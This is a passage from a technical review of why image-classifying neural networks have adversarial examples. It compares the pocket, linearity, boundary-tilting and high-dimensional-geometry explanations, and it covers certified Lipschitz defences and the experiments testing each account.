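Shalizi offered a different explanation, which he labelled speculative. Training rewards a network for classifying a finite set of images correctly, and there are big gaps around each image. Nothing in the training objective requires the network to behave smoothly in those gaps, so a network can meet the objective and still have adversarial examples. (His slides wrongly put the number of training images, ten million, far below the dimension of the input, which is 120,000 for QuocNet. The gaps exist anyway,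 since there would be about 10²³⁶ possible MNIST images even if every pixel could only be black or white.) Goodfellow and colleagues agreed a month later that standard training does not specify resistance to adversarial examples. This explains why nobody should have assumed that networks were smooth, but a network could still have turned out smooth by luck. It also doesn't explain why adversarial examples are so close to correctly classified images and so easy to compute.

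David Choi, also in the audience, wondered whether the cause was high-dimensional geometry. About 3% of a ball's volume lies within 1% of the radius from its surface in three dimensions, but more than 99.9% does in 784 dimensions. If a class's region is similar, almost every point in it is close to a boundary, unless the classifier leaves a very wide margin. However, real images don't fill such a region evenly, so most of them could still be far from the boundary.

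Choi's argument would apply to many kinds of classifier. Shalizi suggested that someone try the attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done fourteen months earlier.

### From a penalty to a guarantee

Szegedy and colleagues proposed adding a penalty on each layer's Lipschitz bound to the training loss, which they thought might reduce the network's error on new images. Gu and Rigazio tried a related penalty in 2014, on each layer's sensitivity to small changes around the training images. Fooling their networks required larger perturbations, but the networks lost some accuracy on unaltered images, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey.

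*Parseval Networks* (Cisse et al., 2017) came closer to the original proposal. Its penalty grows with the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which pushes every singular value of W towards 1. If every layer reaches that target, the product of the bounds is also 1, however deep the network. In practice, training takes only a few corrective steps after each update to limit computation, so the layers end up close to the target but without a strict guarantee.

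Some later networks compute each weight matrix from unrestricted numbers, using a formula that can't produce a singular value above 1. Others use a training algorithm that keeps the matrix within this limit at every update. The loss then has to encourage a wide gap between the top two scores, because a bound of 1 guarantees little if the gap is close to zero. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, but changing the image by an L2 distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase the lead. The network with a bound of 1 was guaranteed to keep its label for any change up to about 0.24.

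Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best certified results on ImageNet in *LipNeXt*, using networks with two billion parameters. One network classified 57.0% of unaltered test images correctly. For 41.2% of the images, it was correct and no change within an L2 distance of 36/255 could alter its answer. Changing one colour value by 36 grey levels moves an image that far. A second network, trained for a distance of 1, classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified figure of 22.4% at that distance, where the previous best was 14.2%. These are large gains, but a distance of 1 is less than half the average for the perturbations that fooled AlexNet. AlexNet also classified more unaltered images correctly in 2012, about 59%, with 60 million parameters.

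On small images, provable guarantees now reduce accuracy much less. Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra computer-generated images, classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly. For 81.7% of images, it was provably correct under any change of size up to 36/255. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends such guarantees to networks that label every pixel of an image.

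These methods don't carry over easily to transformers, the design behind most current language and vision-language models. A standard attention layer multiplies its input by itself, so no finite Lipschitz bound holds for all inputs. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite bound, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, works with any classifier. However, its guarantee holds only with high probability, and Hu and colleagues say it takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image.

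Even a correct theorem can give a false guarantee if the software is faulty. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the code of GloRo, a published method for training and certifying networks. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an L2 distance of 1.58, close to the average for the 2013 examples, although at least some of the certified images had adversarial examples within that distance. A more general risk is that a common method for estimating a layer's largest singular value approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a bound that is too small and therefore a guaranteed distance that is too large.

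## The second explanation: many small changes adding up in a nearly linear model

In December 2014, a year after the first paper, two of its co-authors, Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy, and a new collaborator, Jonathon Shlens, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. The abstract of the 2014 paper, which was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2015, calls the networks' linear nature the "primary cause" of the vulnerability. The linearity hypothesis was meant to explain why linear classifiers fail too, why adversarial examples are so easy to find, and why they transfer.

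### How small changes add up

Karpathy's (2015) blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example with only ten inputs. The input is (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1), and the weights are (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results gives a score of −3, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of about 5% for class 1 and 95% for class 0. Suppose each input with a positive weight is raised by 0.5, and each input with a negative weight is lowered by 0.5. Each change adds 0.5 to the score, so the ten changes take it from −3 to 2, and the probability of class 1 rises to 88%. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would end up above zero only about 1% of the time.

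The same reasoning works for any linear score w·x. A perturbation η changes the score to

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose that no input may change by more than ε, so the maximum norm of η is at most ε. Input i can then add at most ε|w_i| to the score, and it does so when it changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore η = ε sign(w), and it shifts the score by

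w·η = ε Σ |w_i| = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The limit on each input stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the shift grows with n.

AlexNet takes 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier has that many inputs and every weight has size 0.01. With an ε of 0.007, choosing the sign of each input's change to match its weight shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5. If the score is the difference between two classes' logits in a softmax, this shift multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by more than 35,000. With random signs, each input still contributes 0.00007, but the contributions partly cancel, and the typical total is only 0.00007 × √150,528 ≈ 0.027. The matched signs therefore produce a shift about 388 times as large. This fits the 2013 finding that random noise did far less damage than computed perturbations of similar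 size.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds only to the part of the image that lines up with its weights, even if that part is faint and the rest is much stronger.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" demonstrated this effect with a linear classifier (logistic regression) trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, and 99% after every pixel was changed by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same pattern of changes worked for every image when it was added to images of one digit and subtracted from images of the other.

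Karpathy tried something similar on photographs. He reduced 1.2 million ImageNet images to 64 × 64 pixels, trained linear softmax classifiers on them, and altered images by adding a fraction of the weights for the class he wanted the classifier to choose. His best classifier was right only 3.0% of the time. Another, with very weak weight decay, was right 2.8% of the time, and it assigned wrong classes with 100% confidence to altered images that looked virtually identical to the originals. Stronger weight decay made the changes easier to see but reduced accuracy to 1.6%. So hard-to-see changes can mislead a linear classifier of photographs, although these classifiers were already wrong on nearly all unaltered images.

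### Why deep networks might be nearly linear

A deep network would be linear without the activation functions between its layers. Researchers choose these functions partly to make training easy, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this choice keeps networks close to linear.

Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers. At the flat ends of a sigmoid the slope is almost zero, so the gradient fades as it passes back through the network. (Flat sigmoids had also stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack.) A rectifier has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive input and passes the gradient back undiminished. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input,

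h(x) = max_j (w_j·x + b_j),

and can reproduce a rectifier as a special case. *Maxout Networks* (2013), whose first author was also Goodfellow, describes these units as "locally linear almost everywhere" and easy to train with dropout. LSTMs, networks for sequences such as text or speech, carry a stored value from one step to the next largely by addition, which also preserves the gradient. Even with sigmoid units, designers took care to keep most of them in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.

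If this is right, the near-linearity that makes a network easy to train also lets small changes add up. But a network of rectifiers or maxout units is only piecewise linear. As the image changes, some rectifiers switch on or off, and the network then computes a different linear function. The argument about w·x applies only if the slope stays roughly the same over a distance of ε.

### The fast gradient sign method

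The hypothesis makes a prediction that is easy to test. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y. For a small perturbation,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The right-hand side is linear in η, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the perturbation that raises it most is

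η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, then moves every pixel up or down by ε. It needs no target label, repeated search or constant to adjust. For logistic regression, it finds the most damaging perturbation with a maximum norm of ε. For a deep network, it works only to the extent that the gradient at the original image predicts how the loss changes a distance ε away.

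Their best-known example is the panda that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues report that the network's confidence was 57.7% in "panda" before the change and 99.3% in "gibbon" after it. They also measured error rates on whole test sets:

| Model | Data | ε | Error on adversarial examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
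| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 pixels had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Rotating the image vector by a small angle towards the gradient, instead of using the signs of the gradient, also reliably produced adversarial examples.

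The method's success shows that a single gradient is enough to fool a deep network. A strongly curved loss surface could have made that gradient useless. The size of the perturbations alone can't explain the MNIST errors, since random noise of similar size had little effect on the accuracy of the small networks of 2013.

But an ε of 0.25 makes this a lenient test of linearity. It gives a distortion of 0.25, about four times what the 2013 search needed to fool its small networks. In the earlier hand-solved example, with 784 weights of size 0.1 and a score of 3, a step of 0.25 would shift the score by 19.6, more than six times what is needed. With a margin that large, even a gradient that pointed in a fairly poor direction could succeed. The maxout network also still classified 10.6% of the digits correctly after the step, while the 2013 search had fooled other small networks on every digit.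 As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the hypothesis does not easily explain why attacks that recompute the gradient several times work better than one step.

The panda is a harder test because each pixel changed by only about one grey level. But it is a single image, and Goodfellow and colleagues give no error rate for GoogLeNet.

### Scores along a line

Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a 4 by varying amounts ε, forwards and backwards along its gradient-sign direction, and plotted the maxout network's ten scores before the softmax. The scores followed a few long, nearly straight segments. Once ε was large enough, the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε.

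If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, the label should have switched back and forth along the line. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occupy "broad subspaces", although their plot covers only one direction from one image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found that the boundary was close to CIFAR-10 images across subspaces of up to 50 dimensions.

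The plot is weaker evidence that the network is almost linear. Any maxout network has piecewise linear scores, because its units take the largest of several linear functions. The pieces could still be short and have very different slopes, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found large changes in the gradient between images and their fast gradient sign examples.

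### A model that loses confidence

A linear score keeps growing in one direction without limit, so a linear classifier can be most confident about inputs far from anything in its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence is highest near a stored template. In its simplest form, the probability of a class is

p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)),

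where μ is the template and β is a matrix chosen so that the probability falls as x moves away from μ.

At ε = 0.25, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of its adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. The maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%.

The models differed in the same way on pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 noise inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made this error 98.35% of the time, the linear softmax classifier 59.8%, and the RBF network never. These results matched the hypothesis's prediction that models built from linear parts would be overconfident far from the data.

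The RBF network's resistance to adversarial examples lies mostly in its low confidence on them. It still predicts the wrong digit for more than half of them. A user could reject low-confidence predictions, but the network is also much less confident on ordinary digits than a good classifier should be.

Comparing a shallow RBF network with a maxout network also doesn't isolate the effect of linearity. The RBF network stores templates and generalizes poorly, so the two differ in much more than their linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every version that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its own training set. They therefore had no accurate, strongly non-linear deep network to compare with the maxout network.

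### Two other explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether generative training, which teaches a model the distribution of the images themselves, would help it recognize fakes. The networks might have failed because they had learned only to separate the classes, and not what a real digit looks like. The test used a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can classify digits without a separate classifier on top, because a conventional classifier could have introduced the weakness. The model misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of adversarial ones at ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that some other kind of generative training might still work.

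The ensemble of twelve maxout networks described earlier tested another possible explanation, that each network had its own quirks, which would average out over many networks. Its error was 91.1% on examples made against the whole ensemble, so the networks evidently shared many weaknesses. All twelve had the same design and training data, however, and a more varied ensemble might have done better.

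These two results count against rival explanations, but they don't show that linearity is the right one. Networks could share a weakness for another reason, such as relying on the same subtle patterns in the training images.

### Why separate networks make the same mistake

A perturbation doesn't have to match a second model's weights closely to fool it. In the example with 150,528 inputs, suppose a second classifier also has weights of size 0.01, but their signs agree with the first classifier's at only 55% of the inputs. The perturbation made for the first classifier then pushes the second one's score the right way at 55% of inputs and the wrong way at 45%. The net shift is a tenth of 10.5, or about 1.05, which is still almost 40 times the typical effect of random signs. Goodfellow and colleagues give the more general condition that the perturbation must have a positive dot product with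 the second model's gradient and ε must be large enough.

This explains how a perturbation can mislead two models, but not why they often agree on the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. Such a classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data, because a method that generalizes has to pick up patterns the subsets share. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a set of slides by Goodfellow, illustrates this with two logistic regression models whose weights look much alike even though they were trained on different 3s and 7s from MNIST.

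To test the idea, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. If deep networks resemble a linear classifier, the softmax classifier should repeat the maxout network's mistakes more often than the RBF network does.

| Comparison with the maxout network's wrong label | Linear softmax | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Same label, among all examples that fooled maxout | 54.6% | 16.0% |
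| Same label, among examples that fooled both models | 84.6% | 54.3% |

The first row depends on both how often the second model makes a mistake and how often that mistake matches the maxout network's. Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of examples fooling the maxout network that also fooled the second model, which is about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network. When the softmax classifier was wrong, it usually chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network.

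The comparison supports the hypothesis, though less strongly than 84.6% might suggest. Picking one of the nine wrong digits at random would produce a match about 11% of the time, but even very different models should agree more often than that, because some pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, are easy for any classifier to confuse. The RBF network's 54.3% is probably a better baseline. It may be too high, because the RBF network also matched the softmax classifier's wrong label 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component.

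They wrote that their linearity hypothesis accounts for "a significant proportion" of the maxout network's mistakes and of those that transfer, but not all of either. By the figures above, about 35% of the maxout network's mistakes didn't fool the softmax classifier.

The 2013 transfer results fit this explanation less well. If the small networks closely resembled a linear classifier, examples made for a linear model should have fooled them fairly often. But the 100-100-10 network misclassified only 2% of the examples made for the linear model with weak weight decay. This may be partly because those examples were close to the linear model's boundary, but the two models can't have had very similar sensitivities.

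Liu and colleagues found that the agreement on wrong labels seen on MNIST also occurs among large ImageNet networks, and called it the "same mistake effect". But models for the same task don't necessarily share their weaknesses. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues constructed a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

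### Is linearity enough, and is it the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues claim that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, and that linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples in real neural networks. These two claims need different evidence.

The derivation shows that a linear model can have adversarial examples, but whether it does depends on the size of its original score, w·x. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that this score can also grow in proportion to n. In that case, adding inputs makes the perturbation's effect larger, but not relative to the score.

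Suppose that, in the example with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, every pixel is 0.5 above or below a mid-grey image whose score is zero. If these differences all match the signs of the weights, the score is about 753, and a shift of 10.5 hardly matters. If they are unrelated to the signs, the score is typically about 1.9 in magnitude, and the same shift easily overwhelms it. In the second case, the score grows only with √n, where n is the number of inputs, while the shift grows with n, so extra inputs make the model easier to fool. The argument from dimension therefore holds only if the contributions of an ordinary image's pixels largely cancel.

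Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave each image 51 times as many pixels. They trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish 3s from 7s at each size. At both sizes, it took a distortion of about 0.16 to make the machine misclassify 99% of the test digits. Enlarging a digit mostly repeats the information in neighbouring pixels, so the machine's score for the digit grows along with the shift that the distortion causes.

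They also constructed a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Images in one class have a black right half, images in the other have a white right half, and the left half is random noise in both. A trained linear classifier ignores the noise and relies on the whole right half. The only way to move an image to the boundary is to turn its right half grey, and a person would also see the result as halfway between the classes. So linearity alone isn't enough to produce adversarial examples. The classifier must also give weight to many faint patterns that people don't use to tell the classes apart.

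The claim that near-linearity causes adversarial examples is harder to establish. The fast gradient sign method shows that a linear approximation is often good enough to find an adversarial example in a deep network. But a less linear network could still be vulnerable, because a curved boundary can also pass close to an image. Testing the claim would require making a network less linear while keeping everything else, including its accuracy, the same. Goodfellow and colleagues came closest to this with the RBF comparison, but it changed too many things at once.

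The discussion by Goodfellow and colleagues also allows for another cause, the way networks are trained. Unlike a linear classifier, a network with a large enough hidden layer can, in principle, keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. Ordinary training doesn't require this, so the researchers tried to enforce it explicitly by training on adversarial examples.

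## Tests of the two explanations from 2015 onwards

The pocket hypothesis and the linearity hypothesis imply different things about what surrounds an adversarial image. Szegedy and colleagues offered pockets only as a possible explanation and derived no tests from it, so the middle column below follows the most straightforward reading of their suggestion.

| Test | If adversarial images lie in small pockets | If networks are nearly linear |
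|---|---|---|
| Size of the regions | Small and scattered | Broad |
| Random noise added to an adversarial image | Strong enough noise nearly always takes it out of the pocket | Much of the time, the label stays wrong |
| Moving further in the same direction | The correct label soon returns | The scores change steadily and the label stays wrong |
| Linear models | No pockets, so no adversarial examples | Vulnerable, given enough inputs |

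The last row counted against the pockets from the start, since the 2013 paper itself included linear classifiers that the search could fool.

The noise test adds random noise to copies of an adversarial image and counts how many regain the correct label. The 2013 search leaves an image just past the boundary between two classes. If that boundary is flat, random noise is as likely to push the image further across as to push it back, so at most about half of the copies should regain the correct label, however strong the noise. If the image lies in a small pocket, it has correctly classified images all around it, so noise much larger than the pocket should restore the correct label to nearly every copy.

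### Noise added to adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle ran this test in 2015. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: logistic regression and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a 2013 ImageNet network. They then made 100 noisy copies of every adversarial image and of its original at each noise level, with the noise variance ranging from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the perturbation.

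Removing the wrong labels completely took noise with a much higher variance than the perturbation, especially with OverFeat. The adversarial images were therefore not isolated points, although the originals kept their labels under far more noise. Results varied considerably between images. With OverFeat and noise as strong as the perturbation, usually either all 100 noisy copies of an image kept their label or all lost it.

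Logistic regression behaved much as expected for a classifier with a flat boundary. More of its adversarial images returned to the correct class under weak noise than the convolutional network's did, but more stayed misclassified under strong noise.

Random noise spreads over all directions, so a region could pass this test and still be thin in a few of them. Paiton and colleagues therefore tested particular directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They then looked for the boundary along 100 random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary mostly grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. If each perturbation had led to a separate pocket, many of the mixtures should have missed the pockets. They could report distances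 only where the boundary lay within the valid range of pixel values. For the ordinary network, this was sometimes as few as 40% of the mixtures.

The 2013 suggestion that adversarial images lie in small, isolated pockets is wrong for the networks tested. It is hard to reconcile with these results, or with the enlarged perturbations of 2013 that still fooled every network they were made for. Whether adversarial images can be extremely rare and still lie close to every image is a separate question, which later work on high-dimensional geometry answered more clearly.

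### How linear the networks are

Most of the early evidence for the linearity hypothesis came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the object is centred and always about the same size. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, turned to AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, three ImageNet networks. If such a network were linear throughout, a perturbation η would have the same effect on a class score f whatever image x it was added to. Leaving aside a constant, this means

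f(x + η) − f(x) = f(η).

Luo and colleagues found the two sides of the equation completely unrelated. Close to the original image, however, the score for the correct class changed almost linearly along the perturbation. When they predicted the scores with a straight line drawn from the image to a point twice as far away as the adversarial example, the error was orders of magnitude smaller than the equation's. The scores changed more slowly with still larger perturbations, which they attributed to more rectifiers switching off.

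The position of the perturbation also mattered. The part inside a box around the object lowered accuracy nearly as much on its own as the whole perturbation did, while the background part alone left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. Luo and colleagues therefore kept the 2014 explanation for small changes to an object the network recognizes, but rejected it for the network as a whole.

They also tried cropping the altered image to the object, which they called foveation after the small area of sharp vision in the eye. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 78.4% on unaltered images and 0.5% on images with the smallest perturbations they could find. Cropping the perturbed images raised it to 78.0%. GoogLeNet and VGG recovered to within about four points of their original accuracy. Cropping changes the object's position and size, but the network can still recognize it, while the perturbation's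 pixels no longer line up with the weights they were computed to exploit. This fits the idea that a perturbation works through many small changes, matched to the weights, that add up. Cropping is a weak defence because the smallest perturbations only just cross the decision boundary. Making the L-BFGS perturbations about five times as large fooled the networks again, and an attacker who knows the crop can compute a perturbation for it.

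In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur tested linearity more exactly, using an algorithm that finds every point on a line where a network of rectifiers passes from one linear piece to the next. They applied it to the line from a test image to its fast gradient sign example, and to lines of the same length in random directions. The line to the adversarial example had many crossings, usually more than the random lines, so the image and its adversarial version did not share a single linear piece. In one set of results for ordinary networks, the median ratio of adversarial to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76.

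Many crossings would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis if the slopes on either side were nearly the same. So Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was over 250%, and they concluded that they had falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

This conclusion goes too far. Their result rules out a single linear piece and shows that the gradient as a whole changes a great deal, but the fast gradient sign method works as long as the slope along its own direction does not fall much. Suppose a gradient of length 1 acquires an extra component of length 2.5 at right angles to that direction. The gradient has changed by 250%, yet the loss rises along that direction exactly as fast as before. The nearly straight scores that Luo and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with large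 changes in the gradient.

Networks trained to resist attack were more linear, which is harder to reconcile with the 2014 account. They had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, and Paiton and colleagues also found flatter boundaries after adversarial training. If linearity alone made networks vulnerable, these networks should have been less linear. A linear function is easy to fool only if it is steep relative to the score an attack must overturn, so a gently sloping one can be robust.

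### Flexibility

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, attributed adversarial examples to classifiers that are too simple for the task. Their example uses images containing one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is slightly brighter in the vertical class and slightly darker, by the same amount, in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can't separate the two orientations, but it can add up the pixels and use the overall brightness. This classifies every image correctly, yet a faint change in brightness is enough to fool the classifier.

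For 2 × 2 images with a = 0.05, the required L2 distance is 0.1. A quadratic classifier can use the orientation instead:

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄,

where x₁ and x₂ are the pixels of one column and x₃ and x₄ those of the other. Fooling it takes a distance of about 0.71, a change large enough to alter the line itself.

They also proved a general limit. For a linear classifier with no constant term and two equally common classes, the average distance ρ from an image to the boundary satisfies

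ρ ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂ + 2MR,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average images of the classes, R is the error rate and M is the greatest length of any image vector. If the two average images are nearly the same, no accurate linear classifier can be robust, however it is trained. Photographs of objects in many poses may well be like this. The corresponding limit for quadratic classifiers depends on the averages of products of pixels, which can differ between classes even when the average images don't.

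The experiments used support vector machines that distinguished handwritten 4s from 5s. Fawzi and colleagues scaled every image vector to length 1. The average distance from an image to the nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72. The last column gives the length of random noise at which about 1% of noisy copies changed label.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distance to the boundary | Random noise tolerated |
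|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 |
| RBF, wider kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | – |
| RBF, narrower kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | – |

The linear machine tolerated about 12 times as much random noise as adversarial change. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Their formula gives a ratio of at least 8.6 for 784 inputs and the 1% criterion.

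The more flexible machines were more accurate and harder to fool, which supports the view that simplicity helps make classifiers easy to fool. But the RBF distances may be overestimates, because a gradient-based search can stall on a narrow kernel. Deep networks also don't fit the pattern well. Tabacof and Valle found logistic regression no more susceptible than their far more accurate convolutional network, and Bell and colleagues later found small deep networks easier to fool than linear models.

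### A boundary that tilts

Tanay and Griffin agreed that linear models can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity causes them. They constructed a linear classification problem without adversarial examples. They also pointed out that the perturbation for a linear classifier that separates MNIST 3s from 7s looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas GoogLeNet's looks like meaningless fine-grained noise. They considered the MNIST examples a weaker phenomenon and argued that explaining them did not explain GoogLeNet's.

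Their alternative starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others, as if they lay on a thin sheet. A boundary can separate the classes correctly where it cuts the sheet and still lie almost parallel to it. A short step off the sheet then crosses the boundary, though testing on ordinary images would not reveal the problem.

For linear classifiers, they measured the tilt relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average. The tilt is the angle δ between the two classifiers' weight vectors. If the boundary passes midway between the class averages, its distance from each average is proportional to cos δ. With averages 2 units apart, the distance is 1 with no tilt, 0.5 at 60 degrees and about 0.1 at 84 degrees. If the images don't vary at all in the direction of the tilt, the tilt doesn't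 change any image's label.

Tilting the boundary has much the same effect when the images vary slightly in the tilt direction. Tanay and Griffin consider a bell-shaped distribution of images whose variance in that direction is a millionth of that in the other direction. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images, but brings the boundary to about a sixth of its former distance from a typical image.

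Tanay and Griffin traced strong tilting of the decision boundary to overfitting. When they regularized a support vector machine heavily, it approached the nearest-centroid classifier. With too little regularization, its boundary tilted along directions of low variance to fit the training data. This agrees with the effect of weight decay on the linear classifiers tested in 2013.

However, the mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and overfitting poorly explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. That would explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to the set of natural images.

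### Rare errors on a sphere

A third group of explanations attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network classifies each point by which sphere it is on.

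A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new points without error. But a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. Even the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that even a tiny rate of error forces mistakes to be close to most points. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the greatest possible average distance to the nearest mistake is roughly

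Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives about 0.10. Doubling this distance requires an error rate of about one in a million. The networks they trained came close to the limit.

This confirms the less specific half of the pocket hypothesis, that mistakes can be very rare and still close to almost every input. Mistakes are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap at one end of the sphere, but in 500 dimensions even that cap is close to most of the sphere, so the mistakes don't have to be scattered.

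The spheres also show that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold, whereas the tilted-boundary explanation places them off it. They were avoidable in this case, since a network with quadratic units learned a boundary with no mistakes when it was trained on unlimited data. When the same network was trained on only a million points, its estimated error rate was far too low to measure directly, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes.

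### From spheres to images

Real images don't spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, with no proof that robust image classification is impossible. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, examined whether results of this kind apply to images. One of them, a 2018 theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, concerns images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. If a classifier assigns a class less than half of all possible images, the share of that class that it misclassifies, or that lies within L2 distance ε of another label, is at least

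1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the class's highest probability density.

If a class were spread evenly over a tenth of all possible images, U would be 10, and the share at ε = 1 would be at least 93%. For MNIST, ε = 1 is a distortion of only 0.036. But handwritten digits are surely a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns. If a class occupied one part in 10¹⁰⁰, U would be at least 10¹⁰⁰, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 8.5, a distortion of 0.3.

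Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. As resolution rose, the classes occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space, which undermines the assumptions of most such theorems. Attacks at higher resolutions nevertheless needed less distortion for the same success rate. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any mistake, and this difference also shrank as resolution rose. Tanay and Griffin, who tested only linear classifiers on enlarged digits, had found no such effect of size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

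Salvatore and colleagues measured the networks' own classes instead of the images. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that the result was, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated how many dimensions the results covered with the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal direction. Equal variance in 10 directions and none elsewhere gives 10. The network's classes scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the natural images of each class scored about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, a standard network's classes covered over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

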